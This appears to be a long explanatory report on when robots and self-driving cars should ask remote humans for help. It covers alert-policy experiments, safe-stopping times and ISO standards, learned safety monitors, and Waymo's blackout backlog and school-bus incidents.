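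The rewards used in training are simple. The robot gains 1 point for each step on which it explores new ground and loses 1 for each step on which it doesn't. If a person responds to an alert and the robot then covers more ground, the reward is

1 + 10 / (1 + e^−Δ),

where Δ is the added area. This gives about 6 points for a tiny gain and nearly 11 for a large one. If the person responds and nothing improves, the robot loses a point. If nobody responds, it gains a point if it stays stuck, since the alert was justified, and loses one if it gets moving again by itself.

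The network learned from recordings of 134 simulated missions in tunnel-like places with narrow passages, dead ends and rough ground. Because it couldn't try out its own alerts during training, it could overestimate the benefit of an alert in situations where the recordings contain few of them. The training method, conservative Q-learning, counters this by penalizing high estimates for actions that are rare in the recordings.

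This reward gives the person credit for any progress after an intervention, even if the robot would have recovered anyway. To check whether interventions made a difference, the researchers replayed each of 40 simulator situations with and without one. The robot explored 7.7 m² more with an intervention.

In further simulations, Jiang and colleagues compared the policy with a much simpler rule that used the same two predictions. Under this rule, the robot asked for help whenever its predicted progress alone was below 0.2 and the predicted result of help was above 0.2. With simulated expert helpers, the robot explored 199 m² under the fixed rules, 219 m² under the simple rule and 232 m² under the full policy. With simulated novices, it explored 190, 205 and 217 m². The simple rule gave more than half of the full policy's improvement over the fixed rules, so a designer who can't train the full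 policy could still get much of the benefit by using the two predictions.

### Twenty people and a real robot

In the physical test, 20 people, mostly novices, supervised a four-legged Spot robot as it explored outdoors. Each person had three 10-minute sessions in random order: one with no alerts, one with alerts from the fixed rules and one with alerts from the learned policy. They could place a point on the map for the robot to walk to. They also had to check a stream of photographs in which the robot had labeled objects, so they couldn't watch the robot all the time.

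| Measure (average) | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | none | 47% | 63% |
| Time from alert to recovery | none | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Workload (higher is worse) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The robot explored about 14% more ground with the learned policy than with the fixed rules, and participants had less work. Recovery time and trust showed no statistically significant differences, and participants rated the two kinds of alert about equally useful.

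Multiplying the averages gives roughly 8 successful and 9 unsuccessful alerts per session under the fixed rules, compared with 7 and 4 under the policy. Most of the gain in efficiency therefore seems to come from fewer needless interruptions, and perhaps from better timing. People should also be less likely to ignore alerts when fewer of them are needless, but three 10-minute sessions are too short to test that.

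Participants said they judged the robot mainly by its visible behavior, such as stopping, slowing down or going back over the same ground. The alerts were most useful when participants were busy with the photographs, so an operator with nothing else to do might gain little from them. The researchers note that they tested only one exploration task and couldn't reliably tell from their logs which types of failure the alerts helped with.

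### Drivers who look away from the road

A driver in an automated car also has to decide when to take over, but can be hurt by deciding too late. For *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving* (2013), Helldin, Falkman and colleagues put 59 drivers in a simulated car that drove itself through snow. Only one of two groups saw a continuous display of how well the car could cope.

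The drivers with the display took control faster when they had to. They also spent more time looking away from the road and trusted the car less. The researchers concluded that the display let drivers do other things without making the drive less safe, and that these drivers' lower trust better matched what the car could do.

That conclusion depends on the car detecting when it is in difficulty. A driver who watches the display instead of the road will react quickly to snow that the car detects as a problem. If the car's confidence is high but wrong, perhaps because it has misclassified a white truck as sky, the display gives no warning and the driver may be looking at a phone. The drivers who looked at the road more would then have the advantage. This is a form of over-reliance on the car's estimate of its own confidence rather than on its driving.

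Takeover time also shows little about what the driver does next. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), taking over half a second sooner leaves an extra 12.5 m, which helps only if the driver has seen what to avoid. In *Improving the driver–automation interaction*, also from 2013, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath used a measure that reflects more of this, time to collision, which is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it. For example, 40 m at 20 m/s is 2 seconds. When the automation in their simulator failed, drivers who had seen a symbol for its uncertainty had more time left before a collision. They also understood better that the automation could fail and, unlike Helldin's drivers, trusted it more.

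In *Automation transparency* (2019), Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues reported a similar benefit from a display that combined an animated heartbeat with a number. Drivers watched the road more when the car was more uncertain, and they took over more safely in critical situations. But the display interfered with their other task and raised their workload, as feedback had for Desai's robot operators. When people have to keep reading a display, they have less attention for everything else, including the road.

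Operators can also intervene when they shouldn't. A remote operator who sees a car stop for no obvious reason may take control even though the car is about to continue safely. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) found that a visual alert reduced such interventions. A signal to leave the car alone may be as useful as a signal to act, as long as the signal is correct.

### Better decisions without more trust

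The feedback in these studies generally improved what people did, but its effect on trust was inconsistent. Trust fell in Helldin's study and rose in Beller's. It didn't differ measurably in the studies by Jiang and colleagues and Desai and colleagues, although Grantome's grant summary for the project behind Desai's experiment states that status feedback can improve trust. Conlon and colleagues found only small increases that could have been due to chance, but the abstract of their later paper, *'I'm Confident This Will End Poorly'*, reports increased trust.

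The questionnaires could detect differences in how people saw the robot. In the crater study, people who had the better-driving robot rated it about one standard deviation higher on reliability and capability. But a report about the robot's chances hardly affected the ratings. Conlon and colleagues suggest that participants based their answers on the robot's driving and didn't consider how well it judged itself.

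Trust also changes slowly, according to Desai and colleagues, who found that a questionnaire at the end of a run can miss the trust people lost when a robot became unreliable early on. *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012) reported an earlier experiment in which people's trust depended more on their own actions than on the robot's performance. A warning about the next 10 m can change what an operator should do there without changing the operator's general opinion of the robot.

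Using trust to choose between designs is risky. In the Spot study, the fixed rules had the highest average trust score, perhaps because people could easily see why the robot was asking. A company that picked the most trusted alerts would have chosen the ones that interrupted people more and helped less. Higher trust also isn't a good sign if the robot is worse than people think. The less trusting drivers in Helldin's study may have judged their car more accurately, since it struggled in snow.

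### Which results concern harm

All of the robot studies above measured something other than injuries, and some of their measures are much closer to physical harm than others.

| Measure | Where it comes from | What it says about harm |
|---|---|---|
| Time left before a collision | Beller and colleagues | Close to harm, though in a simulator |
| Speed of takeover | Helldin and colleagues | Useful if the driver then does the right thing |
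| Falls into craters | Conlon and colleagues | Stands in for damage to the robot, with nobody nearby |
| Aborted tasks | Conlon and colleagues | The robot is safe but the job isn't done |
| Area explored, number of alerts, recovery time | Jiang and colleagues | Efficiency only |
| Workload | Yanco, Jiang and colleagues | Indirect, since overloaded people may miss hazards |

Researchers use substitute measures partly because accidents are rare. In the Spot study, 20 people each spent 10 minutes with each type of alert, which gives 200 minutes per type. Even if the robot had hit nobody in that time, the true rate could still have been nearly one collision per hour, because the upper 95% limit is about three events per period when none occur. To show that one type of alert leads to fewer injuries than another, researchers would need thousands of hours, or a simulator in which they can make dangerous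 situations common.

Efficiency can be a poor substitute for safety because the two sometimes conflict. The rewards for the Spot policy depend on explored area and include nothing for keeping clear of people. Suppose the robot stops in a tunnel because someone is lying across its path. Under the fixed rules, it sends an alert after 12 seconds without progress. The operator, busy with photographs, sees a stuck robot on a map and sends it forward. If the obstacle avoidance fails to recognize the person, the robot moves toward them. Even if it steps on the person's hand, the training would count the alert as a success as long as the robot gets past and explores new ground.

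## Is it safe for a robot to stop and wait for a person?

Suppose a robot is moving at 0.5 m/s toward someone 1 m away when it detects a problem. It asks a remote operator what to do but keeps moving while it waits, so it reaches the person after 2 seconds. The response times below are illustrative, but none is slow for an operator who was busy with something else.

| Step | Time | Gap to the person afterward |
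|---|---|---|
| The robot detects the problem | 0.5 s | 0.75 m |
| The alert reaches the operator | 0.2 s | 0.65 m |
| The operator works out what is happening | 3 s | contact after 1.3 s |
| The operator decides what to do | 2 s | none |
| The command travels back | 0.3 s | none |

The operator's answer takes 6 seconds, long enough for the robot to travel 3 m. The robot hits the person while the operator is still making sense of the camera image. Even if the operator needed only 1 second to understand and decide, the command would not arrive until the moment of contact. Real help can take longer than 6 seconds. In the Spot study, recovery took 11 to 14 seconds on average.

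The robot therefore has to reach a fallback state before it asks for help. A slow answer then only delays the task, as long as the fallback state stays safe until the answer comes. A robot can safely hold a cold mug for an hour, but it may be able to hold a pan over a hot stove for only a minute.

### How long a stop takes

Stopping also takes time. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) added up the delays in stopping a humanoid that moves small cubes in a factory cell. A light curtain, which detects anything that breaks its beams, guards the cell's open side. It responds in 11 milliseconds, and the stop command normally reaches the robot within about 0.1 seconds. The robot then needs 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to come to a balanced standstill, so the researchers put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds. In 12 trials, they cut the robot's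 communications while it was moving. It came to a standstill 0.5 to 1.3 seconds later and never fell.

In 1.1 seconds, the robot in the first example travels at most 0.55 m, so it stops before it reaches a person who is standing still. If the person walks toward it at 1.6 m/s, they meet after about half a second and the stop comes too late. Safety engineers deal with this by adding distance. ISO 13855, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives the minimum distance between a light curtain and the hazard as

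*S* = *K* × *T* + *C*,

where *K* is the speed at which a person approaches (1.6 m/s for walking, 2 m/s for a reaching hand), *T* is the total stopping time, and *C* allows for how far a hand can get through the curtain before the beams detect it. With *T* at 1.1 seconds, the walking distance is 1.76 m plus *C*. If the stop had to wait for the operator's 6-second answer, it would be at least 9.6 m. A robot that can walk toward the curtain needs more space still, because its own speed adds to the person's.

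### When the fallback state is dangerous

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots that use learned models, lists failed handoffs of control among the hazards. It describes System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method in which engineers ask how each command could cause harm if the controller left it out, gave it at the wrong time or applied it for too long. A stop command can cause harm in any of these ways.

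| Fallback state | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Cut the power | A walking robot falls over, or a gripper drops a heavy pot |
| Hold still | A tilted bottle keeps pouring, a pan overheats, or an arm keeps a hand pinned |
| Retreat | Somebody is standing behind the robot, outside its cameras' view |
| Put the load down | The pan is hot and the nearest surface is within a child's reach |
| Pull over or stop in place | The machine blocks a fire exit or, as stopped robotaxis have done, an ambulance |

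If a robot stops while its arm is pinning someone's hand, the injury can get worse because the arm no longer moves away. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025), the first part of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218, has separate sections on holding position, losing power and moving the robot without drive power. The last section matters when someone has to push the arm off a trapped person.

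Needless stops carry risks too. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) considers a robot that helps with breast imaging and might stop mid-motion because of a brief sensor glitch. It proposes requiring several bad readings in a row before the robot stops, but this delays necessary stops, just as combining readings delays VLA-FAIL's alarms. A robot moving at 0.5 m/s would travel 25 cm during a half-second delay.

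Stopping safely is hardest for legged robots. An ordinary industrial arm or wheeled vehicle can normally stop safely by losing power, and it then stays stopped even if its software crashes. A humanoid needs power, sensors and working software just to stand. Ding and colleagues also point out that stopping too abruptly can knock the robot over. If the command to stop arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to finish the step before it can stand still, so its stopping time depends on where it is in its stride.

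Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, estimate whether a humanoid could still stop safely from its current state. For each state *x*, they define

*V*(*x*) = P(the robot reaches a stable stance in time, without a fall or forbidden collision, if the fallback starts at *x*).

They train a network to predict *V* by starting the fallback from many states in simulation and recording whether it works. Because most states are easy to stop from, they concentrate on those where the network makes the largest errors. If the predicted value drops below a threshold, the robot stops while it still can. A failure detector, which predicts whether the robot will finish its task, does not measure whether it can stop safely. A robot might have a 95% chance of finishing its task and yet be unable to stop for a child.

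### A robot that stops before the bottle spills

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested a fallback on a real robot arm holding an opaque bottle. The bottle was either empty or full of rice, and under its normal policy the arm always tried to pour out the contents. The test counted a spill if more than five grains came out.

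Before each movement, a world model predicted the next 16 steps, or about 1.1 seconds, and a classifier estimated the chance of a spill. If the highest estimate reached a threshold, the fallback took over and stopped the arm. One version used only a camera, and the other also had a touch sensor in the gripper.

The researchers calibrated the threshold on 50 recorded spills, accepting that the system would miss 12%. The threshold was 0.02 with the camera alone and 0.24 with touch added. The camera-only threshold had to be so low because that version often gave real spills a low probability.

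| Bottle | Result in 50 trials | Camera only | Camera and touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Spilled | 7 (14%) | 7 (14%) |
| Full | Fallback took over | 43 (86%) | 43 (86%) |
| Empty | Fallback took over needlessly | 41 (82%) | 20 (40%) |

Both versions came close to the 12% target, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Calibration made the weaker system about as safe as the better one, but the weaker system then stopped on four out of five harmless movements. The touch sensor halved these false alarms because it could help detect whether the bottle was full.

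A miss rate of 14% is tolerable for rice but not for boiling water. The system also had to act before the pour began, because holding still would not stop rice already flowing. A person could not have replaced the fallback, since nobody could answer within the roughly one second of warning. Kim and colleagues ended each trial when the fallback took over, so they did not test what should happen next, such as asking someone whether the bottle was full.

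Their second task shows why one fallback cannot suit every job. The arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate, and the wax had to stay below 72°C. Holding still would let the wax overheat, so the robot had to learn to lift the pan. With only an ordinary camera, it left the pan on the hotplate in 17 of 20 trials. With a thermal camera as well, it lifted the pan every time. A third version was trained with thermal images but had only an ordinary camera during the trials. It also lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though often earlier than necessary because it could not tell precisely when to do so.

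### Why a confidence score is not a protective stop

A protective stop halts dangerous motion when a safety device detects a person. ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions like this one by how rarely they fail, from performance level (PL) a, the lowest, to PL e. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 sets PL d as the default for a protective stop and PL c for an emergency stop, which a person triggers by pressing a button. Ding and colleagues treat the button as a supplement to the protective stop, which has to work even if nobody reacts.

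PL d means a probability of dangerous failure per hour of at least 10⁻⁷ but less than 10⁻⁶. The upper end is equivalent to one dangerous failure in a million hours, or 114 years of continuous operation. Conventional hardware can fail far less often. Ding and colleagues cite an emergency-stop design in which two monitored switches cut the power, with a total probability of dangerous failure of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

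Learned failure detectors are far from meeting the PL d limit. Suppose a robot would injure someone once in 1,000 hours without protection, and a detector prevents 91% of those injuries, the share of failures that FIPER caught in its tests. The robot would still cause 0.09/1,000 = 9 × 10⁻⁵ injuries per hour, 90 times the limit. Showing by testing alone that a detector meets the limit, with 95% confidence, would take about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure.

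The two systems also fail for different reasons. Engineers can estimate how often a power switch will fail from how long such switches last, and can add a second one in case the first sticks. A learned detector can miss a danger even when every part is working, and a new towel or a different lamp, which wouldn't affect a power switch, can change how often this happens.

A confidence score can still make a robot safer by stopping it earlier or more often, as long as the protective stop works without the score. Ding and colleagues' humanoid has a laser-based obstacle stop as well as the light curtain, but they leave the laser stop out of their safety calculation because nobody has established how reliable it is. The protective stop should also work without the system the robot uses to ask for help. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* recommends at least one safety-rated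 way to stop the robot that doesn't depend on the user interface, since speech recognition may miss a patient's request to stop.

### What the standards require

ISO 10218 applies to industrial workplaces that exclude the public. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the first part of the 2025 edition requires more than 20 safety functions, compared with only a few in 2011. IBF Solutions explains several relevant ones, including a normal stop, such as at the end of a shift, that doesn't accidentally release the load, and a reduced speed of no more than 0.25 m/s. That speed would double the 2 seconds in the first example to 4. Very weak robots can meet a lower performance level, usually PL b, and designers can depart from the default levels after a more detailed risk assessment.

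ISO 13482 applies to home and service robots. The current edition, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers wrong autonomous decisions, stopping and stability. It notes that no complete, internationally recognized data on pain and injury limits existed when it was published. The draft revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), has sections on power failure, instability while carrying loads and moving a robot in an emergency, all relevant to fallback states. It warns designers to check whether figures such as standard approach speeds suit elderly people and children. In June 2026 ISO listed the revision as a final draft awaiting approval, and in October *Physical AI* still cited the 2014 edition.

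Humanoids don't yet have their own finished standard. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, a committee draft in June 2026, covers robots that could become unstable without power. It excludes homes and other non-industrial settings, so it wouldn't cover a humanoid carrying hot soup through a house. It also excludes dangerous loads such as acids and molten metal.

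In the European Union, a machine that meets a harmonized standard is presumed to satisfy the legal requirements the standard covers. ISO 10218:2025 became a harmonized standard on 7 September 2026, but under the 2006 Machinery Directive, which is being replaced by the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230. The text of the regulation adopted in 2023 applies from 20 January 2027. It requires autonomous mobile machines, where relevant, to have a supervisory function that alerts a person to dangerous situations and lets that person stop the machine or move it to a safe position. It also requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behavior evolves through machine learning, so a manufacturer that used such a component as a protective stop could not certify it alone.

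### Smaller safety regions around people

A robot that stops whenever a person could conceivably reach it will stop often. Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, try to reduce these stops by predicting where a person's body will be. Their system estimates the positions of 13 joints from camera images and uses the last 2 seconds of movement to predict the next 0.4 seconds. It surrounds each predicted joint with a sphere of radius

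*r* = α × *u*,

where *u* is the network's own estimate of its uncertainty and α is a factor set by conformal prediction. The target is for each sphere to contain the real joint 99.99% of the time.

The robot always has a stop planned before it moves, so it can stop without waiting for a person to answer a question. At each step, the controller combines the next small movement with a braking movement that brings the arm to rest, then checks whether the arm could touch the regions around the person during either movement. If not, the robot makes the small movement. Otherwise, it continues with the last plan that passed the check, which ends in a stop.

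The researchers compared their regions with a model based on ISO 13855, which assumes that any body part could move at 2 m/s in any direction. Their regions had a median volume of 0.090 m³, 7.6 times smaller than the model's 0.686 m³. But the smaller regions missed the real joint position about 32 times as often, in 160 cases per million compared with 5 per million.

A miss is dangerous only if the robot then hits the person. To estimate how often that would happen, Thumm and colleagues took the predictions that had missed and replayed them 265 billion times in simulation, with the person at random places around a robot. Four of these replays ended in a collision that the controller had judged impossible. The hourly rate is

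checks per hour × P(miss) × P(collision | miss).

With 900,000 checks per hour and at least one missed joint in 1.3% of predictions, the raw counts give a rate of about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷. After allowing for chance, the upper bound on the rate was 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ at 99.999% confidence, just inside the PL d limit of 10⁻⁶. The ISO 13855 model had an upper bound of 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ in the same test.

The result depends on how much time people spend near the robot. The simulation had one person, who was in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes per hour. If the risk rises in proportion to that time, the bound passes the PL d limit at just over 2.4 minutes. For someone who works in the robot's path for the whole hour, the bound would be about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, or 25 times the limit. The guarantee also requires new movements to resemble the calibration data, and the researchers removed test movements faster than 2 m/s. Someone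 who stumbles toward the robot may move faster than that and in a way that doesn't resemble the calibration data.

Thumm and colleagues also tried the system on a real arm, which always stopped before the operator could reach it. They say their hourly figure is necessary but not sufficient for PL d, because the standard also has requirements for hardware and software. Their system has one processing channel and no backup, so a fault in that channel could leave the robot relying on a wrong position for the person.

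## What happened when robotaxis asked people for help?

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how remote staff help their self-driving vehicles. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff only advise a truck, and that the truck should stay safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Two incidents involving the robotaxi company Waymo show how such an arrangement can fail. In San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars asked for help at once that staff fell behind. In Austin three weeks later, a remote assistant answered a car's question incorrectly.

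### Advice at Waymo, driving at Tesla

A Waymo car asks for help when a situation is ambiguous, even if it could continue alone. The request goes to an available human assistant certified for that kind of question. The assistant answers or suggests a path, and the car decides whether to use the advice. This is remote assistance, not remote driving, because the car controls its own steering and brakes throughout. In one example from Waymo's letter to Markey, a car delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Other requests only ask whether the cabin is clean. Assistants don't monitor particular cars, so they can't be expected to catch a problem the car has missed.

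Waymo's letter says that these requests are not designed to prevent collisions, which the car has to do by itself. In January 2026, a child in Santa Monica ran into the road between queued cars, and a Waymo traveling at 17 mph braked but hit her. She reported minor injuries. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), an assistant in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, but had no chance to prevent the collision.

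Tesla gives its staff more control. They can advise the car, change its path, reboot its systems, nudge it a short distance or, if nothing else works, drive it. Tesla's letter says they can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and that the car then limits them to 10 mph. This lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo has a more limited tool for getting a stopped car off a high-speed road. An assistant can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph with the wheels at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

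Connection delays matter more for remote driving than for remote assistance, because the driver steers by an image that is already out of date. If the image takes 0.25 seconds to arrive and the command takes another 0.25 seconds to return, a car going 10 mph travels 2.2 m in that time, even if the driver reacts instantly. Tesla did not disclose its delays. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) cites research suggesting that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous, but found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance.

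| Company | One-way delay |
|---|---|
| Waymo, American centers | 150 ms (median) |
| Waymo, Philippine centers | 250 ms (median) |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Nuro | 200 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst |
| Aurora and Tesla | not disclosed |

Waymo's *Advice, not control* compares its delays to the blink of an eye. They are also short next to the time a person needs to answer. Waymo's letter puts the average time from request to answer at "a matter of seconds". A car at 25 mph covers 2.8 m in 250 milliseconds but 56 m in 5 seconds, so how soon an assistant is free to answer matters more than whether they are in Michigan or Manila.

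Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars. About half of its assistants work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in the Philippines.

### Do most requests resolve themselves?

Waymo wrote in its letter that the car resolves the "vast majority" of its requests before an assistant answers. This is plausible, since a delivery truck that blocks a lane often drives off within seconds. But Waymo gave no percentage and withheld its request rates as confidential. An outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, reviewed the assistance program in 2025. According to Waymo, the audit covered training, daily practice and whether the work counted as assistance or driving, so it doesn't confirm the claim either.

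Even if the claim is true, it is weak evidence about safety, because the requests that are resolved without an assistant are probably the easy ones, which leaves the harder ones for assistants.

A car can also resolve its doubt wrongly. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes this as a fault in the car's own behavior. If such a car had asked for help and then driven on before anyone replied, Waymo could have counted the request as resolved.

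The claim also describes typical conditions. Assistants are most likely to fall behind when something unusual confuses many cars at once.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation rose sharply and a backlog formed. The slow responses sometimes added to congestion on already jammed streets.

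According to a San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) summary of the city's account after a public hearing in March 2026, more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* puts the company's whole fleet at the time at more than 2,500 cars across five regions, so the city's figure may count some cars more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and first responders moved at least two of them. Waymo suspended service and resumed it a day later.

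At least three of the cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. A car that stops and waits avoids a collision, but stopping in a traffic lane can still endanger someone several streets away. SFCTA does not report whether the ambulance delay harmed a patient, and counts of robotaxi crashes would not include such an injury.

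Waymo classifies its system as Level 4, which means it should handle its own failures, within set limits, without relying on a person. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that if a car waiting for an answer pauses in an active lane in a way a human driver would not, it arguably belongs in Level 3, where the system can depend on a person to take over.

### Why one power cut can swamp the assistants

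A staff twice as large as normally needed can still fail. Suppose, using invented numbers rather than Waymo's, that 1,000 cars share 20 assistants and each request takes an assistant 30 seconds. Together the assistants can answer 40 requests per minute.

On an ordinary day, each car asks for help once every 50 minutes of driving, so about 20 requests arrive per minute and half of the assistants are busy. If the cars need help for unrelated reasons, such as a fallen branch or a parked truck, more than 40 requests would arrive in the same minute only about once a month, and the assistants would soon catch up.

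Now suppose the power fails and every car meets so many dark signals that it asks after 5 minutes of driving. At first, 200 requests arrive per minute, five times what the assistants can handle. After 5 minutes, about half the fleet is standing still. The jam stops growing only because waiting cars don't ask new questions. If *D* is the number of cars still driving, the queue levels off when

*D*/5 = 40,

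so *D* is 200. The other 800 cars are waiting or getting an answer. At 40 answers per minute, each request takes 800/40 = 20 minutes.

| Situation | Cars held up | Time from request to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, 20 assistants | 10 | 30 seconds |
| Blackout, 20 assistants | 800 | 20 minutes |
| Blackout, 40 assistants | 600 | 7.5 minutes |
| Blackout, 20 assistants, cars ask half as often | 600 | 15 minutes |
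| Blackout, 20 assistants, cars ask a tenth as often | 10 | 30 seconds |

In reality, some cars would resolve their own questions, which would shorten the queue, while others would block the cars behind them. Smith saw robotaxis blocking one another in images of the blackout and notes that staff may have to free particular cars before others can move, which is hard for a system that treats every car separately. Smith also speculates that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests could have made the delays longer than a staff shortage alone would.

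Under the cost rule, waiting counts as a small harm on an ordinary day and a large one in a blackout. A car that uses the same trigger on both days asks far too often during the blackout, and each request makes other cars wait longer. A better trigger would account for the length of the queue of requests, so a car would not ask if it could safely treat the signal as a four-way stop. A car that can't should leave the traffic lane before joining the queue.

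The cars also asked nearly the same question at each dark signal, so one decision could have settled most of the requests. Waymo's main change works this way. The company said it had set up its confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was small, and that it was now sending cars information about regional outages so they could cross dark intersections more decisively. In the illustration, this kind of change would help more than doubling the staff. But a shared instruction can be wrong for every car at once, and an update about power cuts may not answer the questions cars would ask during a flood or an earthquake.

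### What critics and the city wanted

In Insurance Journal's report, Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said regulators should require a company that mishandled a blackout to prove it can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics center at George Mason University and formerly advised the federal road-safety regulator, wanted federal rules for remote operations and backup staff for catastrophic failures. Both said companies should need additional permits once their fleets exceed a certain size.

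Backup staff would have to start quickly. In the illustration, keeping waits short during the blackout would take about 100 assistants instead of 20. Half the cars would have stopped within 5 minutes, so staff on call at home might arrive after the ambulance was already stuck.

At the hearing, Waymo apologized and blamed the surge in requests, which had also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders. San Francisco officials complained of unreliable communication and said one response had taken almost an hour. They also said removing stalled cars was not the city's job, and Waymo's representatives acknowledged this. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* describes a similar problem in Austin, where a police officer had to leave the scene of a mass shooting to move a stalled Waymo.

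Waymo told the hearing that it had adjusted its driving software, given hotline dispatchers more training and created a triage system for urgent problems. It would not say how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many assistants it had for each car, or when it would have more capacity. Without those figures, the city can't tell whether the changes would prevent another backlog.

After its cars drove into freeway construction zones in spring 2026, Waymo changed its software and operations. The changes include more remote assistance for a car that enters such a zone, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

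### The wrong answer in Austin

Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first, and three other vehicles then passed the bus.

A robotaxi asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed the bus before an assistant in Novi replied "No". The robotaxi then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed, but nobody crashed. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate companies. The report draws on video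 from the bus's cameras and other evidence.

The car was right to be uncertain, stopped before asking for help, and asked a clear question. But the person who responded gave the wrong answer, which led the car to leave a safe position. If it had waited for the bus to leave, it would have obeyed the law.

Waymo says its cars can reject bad advice, and Markey's office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. The type of advice probably matters. A car can check a suggested path against its own sensors, as it did when it detected the cyclist. But if it can't tell whether a bus's signals are active and asks a person, it has little basis for rejecting the answer.

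It can still treat the answer as evidence instead of as fact. Suppose, for illustration, that the car puts the chance of active signals at 60%, and that assistants get this question wrong 5% of the time. After a "No", the chance is still

(0.6 × 0.05) / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95) ≈ 7%.

Waiting for the bus might take a minute, while driving on could kill a child, so a 7% chance is a good reason to wait. If a second assistant also said "No", the chance would fall to about 0.4%, but only if their mistakes were independent. Two people looking at the same unclear camera image might well make the same mistake.

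Nobody has yet explained publicly why the assistant said "No". Markey's office asked whether the assistant had an American driver's license and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Neither seems a likely explanation, because the assistant worked in Michigan, not the Philippines, and the usual delay of 150 milliseconds makes little difference when the car and the bus are both standing still. The NTSB's page was still marked preliminary in September 2026 and gave no probable cause. The agency expected its investigation to take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, so its final report is unlikely before 2027.

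### Waymo's record around school buses

The Austin school district had already reported other Waymo cars passing its buses, and in November 2025 it asked the company to stop operating while buses were picking up and dropping off children. Waymo refused. It told CBS News that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses each week, that none of the reported events had led to a collision, and that its cars perform better around buses than human drivers do.

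Koopman disagrees in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, where a rough calculation suggests that Waymo's cars break school-bus laws perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. Koopman also criticizes Waymo for two failed fixes and for neither putting safety drivers in its cars nor using tracking apps to avoid buses. Settling the disagreement would require knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each meet in Austin, but Waymo's statement gives only a rough national figure. Human drivers don't set a high standard, since they drove the other five vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street.

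The federal regulator, NHTSA, also doubts that the software update worked. On 6 November 2026, it opened an investigation into 2,895 Waymo cars. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that most of the school-bus incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished the update in November 2025. The published accounts don't show how many of these incidents involved a request for help. Investigators need to separate mistakes by assistants from cases where the car set off by itself, because the two need different fixes.

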